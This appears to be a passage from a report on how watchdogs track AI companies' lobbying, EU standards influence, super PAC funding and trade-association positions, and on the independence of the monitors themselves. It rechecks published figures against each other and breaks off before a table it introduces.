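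The choice of unit affects the count much more. A lobbyist who works on AI for five clients in a year is one person but five lobbyist-client pairs. The yearly totals count each pair once, even if it lasts all four quarters.

| Unit | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |

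The number of lobbyist-client pairs grew faster than the number of lobbyists because the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. Tanglis and O'Grady consider pairs the better gauge of activity, and pairs do reflect the additional clients that a headcount misses. But neither count measures effort, since a lobbyist who raised AI once for a client counts as much as one who worked on nothing else all year.

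The 3,570 people were 26% of all federal lobbyists in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. This percentage includes anyone who reported AI as some part of their work, so it doesn't measure how much lobbying was about AI. The total of 13,699 federal lobbyists comes from OpenSecrets, so the percentage also depends on two organisations having handled duplicate and misspelt names in much the same way.

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the number of federal lobbyists on all subjects rose by only 1,036. More than half of the increase in AI lobbyists must therefore reflect AI spreading through existing work, or at least through descriptions of it, rather than growth in the profession. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because every client now has AI somewhere in its business.

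Public Citizen's figure of 82% for the corporate share is 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs. Public Citizen calls these 5,016 "lobbyists", but it found only 3,570 people in total. Readers can't work out from this how many people lobbied for companies, because the same person may represent both a company and a university.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Intuit, best known for tax software, 51, and Google 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 clients listed, so each had 28 or fewer. The ranking shows which large organisations mention AI in their filings, but it is a poor guide to who is lobbying hardest over frontier models.

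### Checking the monitor's arithmetic

Public Citizen has published several figures for the growth in data-centre lobbying. The PDF of *Generative Influence* puts it at 497% over three years. In the web version, Tanglis and O'Grady give 449% for the same period, although "nearly 500 percent" still appears in the key findings. The press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, rounds the figure up to "an astonishing 500%".

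Public Citizen found 68 data-centre lobbyists in 2022 and 406 in 2025, so the correct increase is 497%. The web version's figure of 449% matches the growth from 2023, when the count was 74. That year was probably used as the starting point by mistake, because the sentence containing the figure still refers to 2022.

Almost all of the three-year growth in data-centre lobbying took place in 2024 and 2025, a pattern not visible in any of the percentages. The yearly count barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then doubled to 153 in 2024 and rose to more than two and a half times that in 2025.

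The report also lists 1,448 lobbyists for software and services companies, or 30% of the total, but 1,448 is 24% of all the pairs and 29% of the corporate ones. A share of 30% implies a total of about 4,800, which might be the figure for individual companies without their trade associations. The press release repeats the 30% as a share of "all AI lobbyists", which is wrong on any of the published totals.

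None of these slips affects the main finding, because the growth in lobbyists, clients and pairs follows from the published counts. They show why anyone quoting a monitor's percentages should recalculate them from the raw numbers, and why monitors should publish those numbers. If Public Citizen had given only the percentages, an outsider could have seen that 449% and 497% were inconsistent but not which was right.

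### What the spending totals cover

Monitors can also use filings to add up spending. The day after the October 2026 deadline, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog, totaled new disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the three companies together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, when the total must have been about $4.7 million. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

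POGO's choice of three companies leaves out the biggest spenders. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives 2025 lobbying totals of $26.29 million for Meta, $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $9.36 million for Microsoft. Meta spent an average of about $6.6 million a quarter in 2025, not far below what POGO's three companies spent together in the third quarter of 2026.

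It makes sense, though, to leave the larger companies out of a figure for AI, because a filing's total covers every issue in it and the filer doesn't have to divide the money between them. Two utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, reported $360,000 and $460,000 for the last quarter of 2025. Spotlight PA (2026) notes that American Electric Power's lobbying was only partly about data centres, and Exelon's filing lists data-centre growth beside other energy issues. A monitor can conclude that American Electric Power spent at most $360,000 on data-centre lobbying under that filing. Dividing the total by the number of issues would give a more precise figure, but it would be a guess, because outsiders don't know how the lobbyists spent their time.

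The same limit applies to Amazon, which lobbies as a retailer, an employer and a cloud company. It matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic because AI is nearly all they sell, but even their totals combine spending on safety rules with spending on subjects such as government contracts. Adding companies' totals to those of lobbying firms can also count some money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists includes what it pays outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same payments as income.

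The totals also don't show which side the money was on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO adds that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill that aimed to override state AI laws. POGO's total includes any money Anthropic spent on that campaign and any that OpenAI spent the same year asking for the opposite.

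Steinhauser is right about the imbalance in resources. Truthout found that groups working on AI governance typically reported spending in the low six figures or less in 2025, while a major defence firm might report millions. But these filings omit some of both sides' efforts to influence policy. Tanglis and O'Grady point to the meetings where power-market operators consult interested companies, and where a former head of the federal energy regulator now represents data-centre firms. Election spending appears in separate records.

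### Following lobbyists in Brussels

The EU has no equivalent of the US quarterly filing, so monitors there combine three kinds of record. Organisations that lobby the EU's main institutions use the EU Transparency Register to report their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range, and the proposals they are following. Commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, including the date and subject. Under the EU's access-to-documents law, any citizen or resident can request the minutes of a meeting and any papers the company handed over. These documents can show the wording a company wanted, which US filings never do.

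Like US filings, the register does not separate spending on AI from other lobbying. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. If that figure comes from the register, as such totals usually do, it covers all of the companies' EU lobbying, and nobody can work out how much went to AI.

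Official records were not enough for an investigation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission drafted between September 2024 and the summer of 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, relied on interviews with insiders and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. The EU register covers lobbying of EU institutions, so it would not have included those papers.

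More than 1,000 parties asked to take part in the drafting, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. The other 350 or so organisations, including smaller firms, academics and rights groups, attended larger meetings where they had to submit questions beforehand and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft.

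Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. It was right by headcount, since at most slightly more than 30 of the nearly 400 participants were model providers. But as with the US figures, the two sides were using different measures. Corporate Europe Observatory was counting access to the people writing the text, and providers had much more of it.

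The confidential papers are the investigation's best evidence. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The third draft included that change and also softened a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets into "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

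The match is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or that both copied from a common source such as a trade association. It is weaker evidence that their lobbying caused the change. The US government was also pressing the Commission over the code, and the experts may have had their own reasons. A stronger test would be to list everything the companies asked for, including the requests that failed, and calculate how often the next draft moved toward their position. The same applies to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, which compares the companies' lobbying positions with a later Commission package of changes to data and AI laws.

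The Commission rejected the accusation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for model providers, unless Regnier meant only that everyone could comment on the drafts. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the investigators a better defence. He said the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that some participants praised how inclusive the process was, even as they complained about its speed and the technical knowledge it required.

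The two groups also found that all three consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for instance, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in June 2025. However, Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, told them that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

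### Counting a committee with no public list

A company that follows one of the technical standards supporting the AI Act is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, once the Commission has approved that standard. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, gave the drafting to a joint committee called JTC 21. They publish no list of its members, and under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who else attended meetings.

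Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) therefore built a list from LinkedIn. The researchers searched for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, then added others from colleagues' posts and conference biographies, for a total of 143 people.

| Who they worked for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
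| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the 143 experts on the Observatory's list. The Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every name. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials put the number of experts at more than 200. With exactly 200 experts, the share would be 39% if none of the 57 missing people worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did. The list alone therefore cannot prove that industry had a majority.

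Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have an obvious motive to advertise a seat on the committee, so the Observatory seems too confident when it says it sees no reason to think some groups were more likely than others to mention their membership online. The published lists of national committees, which feed into the European one, are better evidence of an industry majority. More than half of the French and British members came from industry, as did 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands. The Commission also conceded in its January 2025 reply that industry was still the majority, and called this a natural feature of technical work.

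A year later, in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire launched within the committee in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This may differ from the Observatory's count because the membership changed or because the questionnaire counted consultants as independent. Moving the 24 consultants out of the industry group in the Observatory's sample would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't check because the questionnaire's results are on a members-only platform.

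A count of people may not show who has influence. National delegations cast the votes on draft standards, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told the Observatory of seeing people from seven countries make similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Large companies don't always win, though. US companies pushed the committee to adopt an existing international standard on managing AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable because it dealt with risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights.

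In May 2025 the Observatory also filed a document request with the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing who the experts worked for. Yet several Commission officials can log in to the standards bodies' platform, where the Commission says the minutes are stored. The access law covers documents that an institution holds, so when a private body writes the rules and officials read its papers on the body's website, the public may be unable to obtain them. The Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its answer, but did not.

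By then it had complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, pointed out that the EU's top court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration but encouraging the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The membership figures are therefore no easier to check than they were in January 2025.

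### Setting statements beside positions on bills

These counts don't show whether a company's lobbying matches its public statements about safety. To check this, a monitor has to record the company's position on particular bills, with the date and stated reason. The Future of Life Institute does this in the evidence sheets for its AI Safety Index. The table summarises one sheet, whose latest entries are from 2025. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was a state bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws.

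| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Preemption of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Chief executive supported it | No public information found |
| DeepSeek | No public information found | No public information found |
| Zhipu AI | No public information found | No public information found |

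OpenAI's position on SB 1047 conflicted with a public statement its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI then opposed the bill, which the AI Now Institute describes as setting baseline documentation and review requirements for the largest companies and a very narrow class of models. According to the Future of Life Institute's sheet, OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put US firms at a disadvantage. It also warned that the bill could harm national security by driving advanced research abroad. The following year it backed preemption, giving the related reason that a single national framework would work better than conflicting state rules.

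This explanation is coherent, since the statement Altman signed did not mention any policy. But a company that would rather have no binding rules could give the same explanation, and the sheet alone can't show whether OpenAI objected to this bill or to any such law. A better test is whether OpenAI supports a federal bill with comparable safety duties, which monitors may be able to check against the three proposals before Congress in December 2026.

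Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The Institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their positions on legislation into line with their safety commitments. xAI was included in the criticism even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly backed SB 1047, which shows why support for one bill is not enough to judge a company's record.

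Anthropic's entry shows why the version of a bill matters. The company objected to the original text, helped soften it, and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Recording its position as only "supported" or only "opposed" would be wrong for part of 2024.

The sources behind such a sheet also need checking. At least eight of its links carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so the researchers apparently found some of their evidence with a chatbot made by one of the companies they were grading. That does no harm if someone then read each article, and others can follow the links to read the articles themselves.

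Deciding whose position a document expresses is harder. The sheet records that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google DeepMind it records only that groups with ties to the company opposed the bill. Both entries cite the same letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association. The letter should be treated the same way for both companies, and it may not be good enough evidence of either's position.

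## Tracing money through trade associations, advocacy groups and election committees

A company that lobbies in its own name files a report under that name, but if it pays a trade association, advocacy group or election committee to make its case, the public may see only that organization's name. To trace the money back to the company, a monitor needs a record of each payment along the way, and some of these payments have no public record.

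### Which record shows which link

A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A dark money group is often a nonprofit registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. According to *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, such a group does not have to name its donors, and it does not have to disclose its totals until it files its yearly tax return. It can spend on elections as long as that is not most of what it does. If it buys advertisements about federal candidates or gives to a super PAC, the spending appears in FEC records, but these usually list only the group, not its donors.

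| Record | Links it can show | What it omits | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEC reports | A super PAC's donors, transfers and suppliers | Who funded a nonprofit donor; whom a supplier paid | Monthly or quarterly, with faster reports on large advertising purchases |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Officers, total income, grants to other groups | Donors' names; each member's dues | Up to about 11 months after the year ends |
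| State campaign registers | Donors to state candidates and ballot measures | Varies by state | Varies by state |
| Advertising libraries | The advertisement, its dates and the committee that paid | The committee's donors; advertisements elsewhere | Usually within days |
| Company registrations | Date of formation and official address | In Delaware, usually the owners | Soon after registration |

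Disclosure delays matter most just before an election. In the last weeks of the 2026 campaign, super PACs had to report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but they did not have to disclose gifts received after 14 October until 3 December, a month after the election. Tax returns take even longer. With the usual extension, a nonprofit can report money it received in January 2026 as late as November 2027.

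When a monitor cannot find a group's tax filings, the group may not legally exist. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the dark money arm of the Leading the Future network, also led the Digital First Project. The project billed itself as a nonprofit, but Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that it did not exist in any legal sense. A monitor who assumed it was a nonprofit could have waited years for a tax return.

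### From a donor to an advertisement

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by the US election-law nonprofit Campaign Legal Center, lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the industry's main donors. Public records show most of the path his money takes to voters.

On 12 September 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker. Leading the Future passes most of its money on. Koltai (2026) used FEC filings in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans.

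Koltai then looked up both committees in Google's public library of political advertisements. In two advertisements that do not mention AI, Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission told voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior".

A voter who sees the name Think Big can therefore trace it to Leading the Future, and then to the Brockmans and the other donors. But Leading the Future pools their gifts, so nobody can match one donor's money to one advertisement. Google's library also covers only Google's services. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that keeps its own collection, acknowledges in *AI Super PACs* (2026) that it cannot catalogue every digital advertisement.

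Payments are also hard to trace from the committees to the firms that made the advertisements. In May 2026 the Center filed an FEC complaint, described in its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), alleging that Think Big and American Mission each paid nearly all their money to a single new company set up to hide the real suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations by late October.

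Suppliers are allowed to hire subcontractors, so the complaint depends on whether the two companies are genuine suppliers. The answer also matters because a super PAC must act independently of the candidates it supports, and a list of its real suppliers could show whether it shares a consultant with one of those candidates.

### Rebuilding the $180 million

According to the Campaign Legal Center, the industry gave over $180 million before the midterm elections. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Brockman, Sam Altman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Koltai reports that the Leading the Future network received $125 million from the Brockmans, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. These two sums probably make up most of the total. The remaining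 $15 million or more may include $10 million that OpenAI pledged to a child-safety coalition, though this is a guess.

The table shows the main groups on both sides, along with three super PACs that Meta funds.

| Groups | Type | Main known donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission, Building the Future | Super PACs | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Light regulation under one national framework |
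| Build American AI | Dark money group | Leading the Future; others undisclosed | Light regulation under one national framework |
| Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values | Super PACs | Public First Action, Anthropic staff | Stronger safeguards |
| Public First Action | Dark money group | Anthropic; others undisclosed | Stronger safeguards |
| American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future, Making Our Tomorrow | Super PACs | Meta | Fewer state AI rules; support for candidates in both parties |

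Meta committed $110 million to its three super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Adding the $125 million and the $40 million would bring the total to $275 million, so the Center must have left out most or all of Meta's money. The Center's total covers only certain donors, not the whole industry.

Much of the $125 million also seems to be absent from the FEC's records. Citation Needed's post-election count shows that the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million, including $75.1 million raised by Leading the Future. The cash balances support the lower figure. If Leading the Future had raised $125 million and spent $52 million, it would have had about $73 million left, but the whole network had $34 million in late October (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

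The missing $44 million or so may have gone directly to Build American AI, which had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future combines its money with that of affiliated groups in its announcements, which would explain the higher total. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

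On the pro-regulation side, the hidden money does reach super PACs. According to Koltai's figures, Public First Action gave $24.3 million to its three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its own gifts could not go towards elections. If Public First Action kept to that condition, all $24.3 million came from other donors, whom it does not have to name.

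Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* used the same reasoning earlier in the year, when the sum was $5.5 million. The article notes that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue, while Leading the Future's super PAC discloses all its donors. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly to the super PACs, so he appears in their filings. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

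The Campaign Legal Center's description of the $180 million as an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates also doesn't quite fit Anthropic's $40 million, which was formally given on the condition that it pay for something else. But a gift that covers a group's policy work frees other donors' money for elections, so a monitor has good reason to count the $40 million and should print the condition beside the amount.

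FEC forms ask individual donors for their employer, and a tracker that groups gifts by employer can make personal gifts look like the employer's own. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3,154,900 under Anthropic's name, but the entries beneath add up exactly to the gifts of six people who work there, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The page also lists $500,000 under the University of California, almost certainly Cohen's gift, which can make it look as though a public university funded a super PAC.

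Companies can also take advantage of the distinction between a firm and its people, or between two legal entities. Brockman donates in a "personal capacity", while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The AI search company Perplexity is barred from spending on federal elections because it is a government contractor, but Transformer found that Leading the Future had received $100,000 from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

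### The totals after the November elections

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from White's tracker that Sataua reported the day after the vote. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) later put combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The Leading the Future network spent $37.6 million of the AI money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

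Other totals from the same year look inconsistent because they cover different things. In June, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted money that 17 groups had raised. Four days before the election, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counted only what pro-AI groups had spent directly on candidates.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Compiled by |
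|---|---|---|---|
| Over $237 million | 12 June | Money raised by super PACs and other groups | Tech Oversight Project |
| Over $180 million | 29 September | Gifts from certain AI companies and individuals | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $29 million | 30 October | Pro-AI groups' direct spending on candidates, without dark money groups | Rouhandeh |
| $79 million | 4 November | Super PAC spending on House and Senate races, by both sides | Sataua, from White's tracker |

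The $180 million and $79 million figures can both be right, because much of the difference is unspent cash or money for campaigns that name no candidate, such as Build American AI's promotion of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Totals of money raised also have to exclude transfers between affiliated groups. Otherwise, the $40 million that Leading the Future passed to its two affiliates would count twice, once when donors gave it and again when the affiliates received it. White's tracker avoids this double counting, which is why it lists Think Big as having raised only $5.5 million.

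Published totals can differ slightly even for a single candidate. Sataua found that Think Big had spent $259,574 in support of the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, while CNBC had reported $310,000. Committees amend their reports, and trackers copy them on different days, so a published total should include the date its data was copied.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, lost by Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. White found that crypto and AI super PACs won every race in which their candidate was already the favourite, but spent most of their money in competitive races backing candidates who lost. A network can raise its win rate by spending small sums on safe candidates, so the rate is a poor measure of its influence.

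### A child-safety coalition with one funder

Spending on state policy can be harder to notice. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a child-safety bill sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two organizations then proposed rival ballot measures, but on 9 January Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they would both support a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

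The day before that announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was still its only funder in April. A San Francisco Standard report that month, summarised by the software company Mysterium VPN, brought the arrangement to wide attention. Emails to child-safety groups in February had described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI.

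By then the ballot measure was on hold and its backers were negotiating with the state legislature. The coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, and some did so without knowing how involved OpenAI was. At least two withdrew when they found out. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

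OpenAI had openly supported the measure, announcing it jointly with Common Sense Media. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told KQED in January that the partnership was very appealing to the company. The announcement credits Common Sense Media with writing the measure, so the phrase in the emails had some basis. But this doesn't explain why the coalition's website left out the company that paid for it. A local television story, reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, even described OpenAI as joining forces with the coalition.

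Some groups objected to the policy as well as the secrecy. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. A child-safety group that disagreed with EPIC about the measure could still want to know that a company facing such lawsuits was paying for the campaign.

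California requires political committees to register and to report their large donors, so the state's records are the place to check a group like this. Small nonprofits rarely have staff assigned to do that. A monitor can help by saving the coalition's website and outreach emails and comparing them with the registration, so that others can verify a complaint from someone who feels misled.

### Holding members to an association's position

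Other coalitions name their members from the start. America's AI Deployer Council, which represents businesses that use AI, launched in November 2026 with seven named companies and an open letter (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*). Even a full membership list does not establish that every member supports everything the association asks for.

Two data-centre groups show the difficulty of tracing money through trade associations. The AI Infrastructure Coalition launched in November 2025 with former members of Congress Kyrsten Sinema and Garret Graves as co-chairs. Tanglis and O'Grady list Meta, Microsoft, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, ExxonMobil and the utility Duke Energy among its members. The Data Center Coalition has many of the same members, plus OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 it hired lobbyists to approach the White House and other agencies.

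These companies presumably all want more data centres, but on different terms. Duke Energy sells electricity and data-centre operators buy it, so they could easily disagree about who should pay for new power lines. If the AI Infrastructure Coalition took a position on that, at least one member might dislike it. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the same data-centre group, but Brockman and Anthropic fund opposing political networks, so readers can't infer either company's view of safety law from a joint position on electricity.

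US lobbying law helps only a little in identifying who funds a trade association's lobbying. An association's filing must name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and actively helps to plan or control it. The filing need not name members listed on the association's public website, unless they largely control the lobbying, so it may reveal no more than the website does.

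Monitors use four tests to decide how far a position belongs to a member:

- **A board seat** shows that the company had a chance to shape the position, but the minutes that would show how its director voted are rarely public.
- **Dues** show how much the company contributes, but a monitor depends on companies that publish their own payments, and dues also pay for conferences and technical work.
- **Public dissent** is good evidence if it is dated and addresses the same bill. It costs little, though, if the company keeps paying for the lobbying it criticises.
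- **Resignation** is the strongest signal, but a company may leave to save money, so the monitor still needs the reason.

Companies sometimes give up a leadership role in an association without leaving it. In 2009 Nike resigned its seat on the board of the US Chamber of Commerce over climate policy but remained a member, while Apple left the Chamber altogether. A tracker that recorded only membership would not have shown Nike's protest.

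One argument for holding members responsible for an association's lobbying is that their dues pay for it, whether or not they approve. A large company can also object or leave, so its silence is partly a choice. If monitors never attributed the lobbying to members, a company could praise regulation in its own name while paying an association to fight it.

However, a small member may have had no say in the association's position and may have joined for reasons unrelated to the bill. A company that resigns after every disagreement loses the chance to moderate the association from inside, and outsiders cannot see the internal arguments a member has won.

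The more control a company has over an association, the more responsibility it should therefore bear for the association's lobbying. A company that holds a board seat, pays large dues and has stayed silent on a major bill has little basis for disowning the association's lobbying on it. For an ordinary member, the monitor can ask whether the company supports the association's position on that bill, and publish the answer. Without an answer, the monitor should list both Anthropic and OpenAI as "member of the Data Center Coalition, own position unknown".

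## The monitors' own independence, errors and survival

Monitors ask who funds a trade association and whose interests it serves. Companies can fairly ask the same about monitors, several of which campaign for laws that the companies oppose.

### Money, campaigns and personal ties

The Future of Life Institute's independence is the most open to question, because it grades companies while campaigning for stricter rules. In a 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, its policy director, Mark Brakel, criticised large AI companies' lobbying and asked them to make it match their public statements on safety. A year later, the Institute's AI Safety Index included much the same advice for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The advice may well be right, but readers can't tell how much of it came from the reviewers' evidence and how much from the Institute's existing campaign.

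Elon Musk gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he launched xAI. xAI's F in the Index suggests that the gift did not lead to lenient grading. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a much larger gift in cryptocurrency in 2021.

The Institute's main safeguard is its panel of seven outside reviewers, whom it says it chose for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on California's SB 53. Encode also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on Encode and the Institute in 2025. Revanur knows AI policy well, and OpenAI's second place in the Index does not suggest retaliation. But most people would say that a reviewer has a conflict of interest in grading a company if her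 organisation has taken sides in a lawsuit against it.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one reviewer was unusually hard on one company. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one who graded a company a full letter lower in each would cut its overall score by about 0.14. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so one reviewer being slightly stricter or more lenient could have decided its grade.

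Other monitors have much less money. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in 2024, according to its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston (Field 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston denies taking money from Musk. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, refuses corporate donations. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

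Monitors could soon depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with the companies they grade. In Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects employees made rich by AI companies' stock market listings to start funding policy work within a year, and argues that AI safety groups should diversify their funding before then. The OpenAI Foundation also has enormous reserves, but it shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A monitor that took its money would struggle to present its grade of OpenAI as independent.

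### How much two indicators can move a grade

A monitor's views can also affect its results through what it chooses to measure. Two of the Index's 37 indicators concern the Institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

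Both belong to the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators and counts for a sixth of the overall score. If the ten count equally, each makes up a sixtieth of the total, so raising one from an F (0) to an A (4.0) adds about 0.07 to a company's score, and raising both adds about 0.13.

Even a change this small could matter, because several companies are very close to a grade boundary. The table shows the possible effect of a single change, assuming equal weights, full marks for a yes and none for a no. It also assumes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has endorsed the statement.

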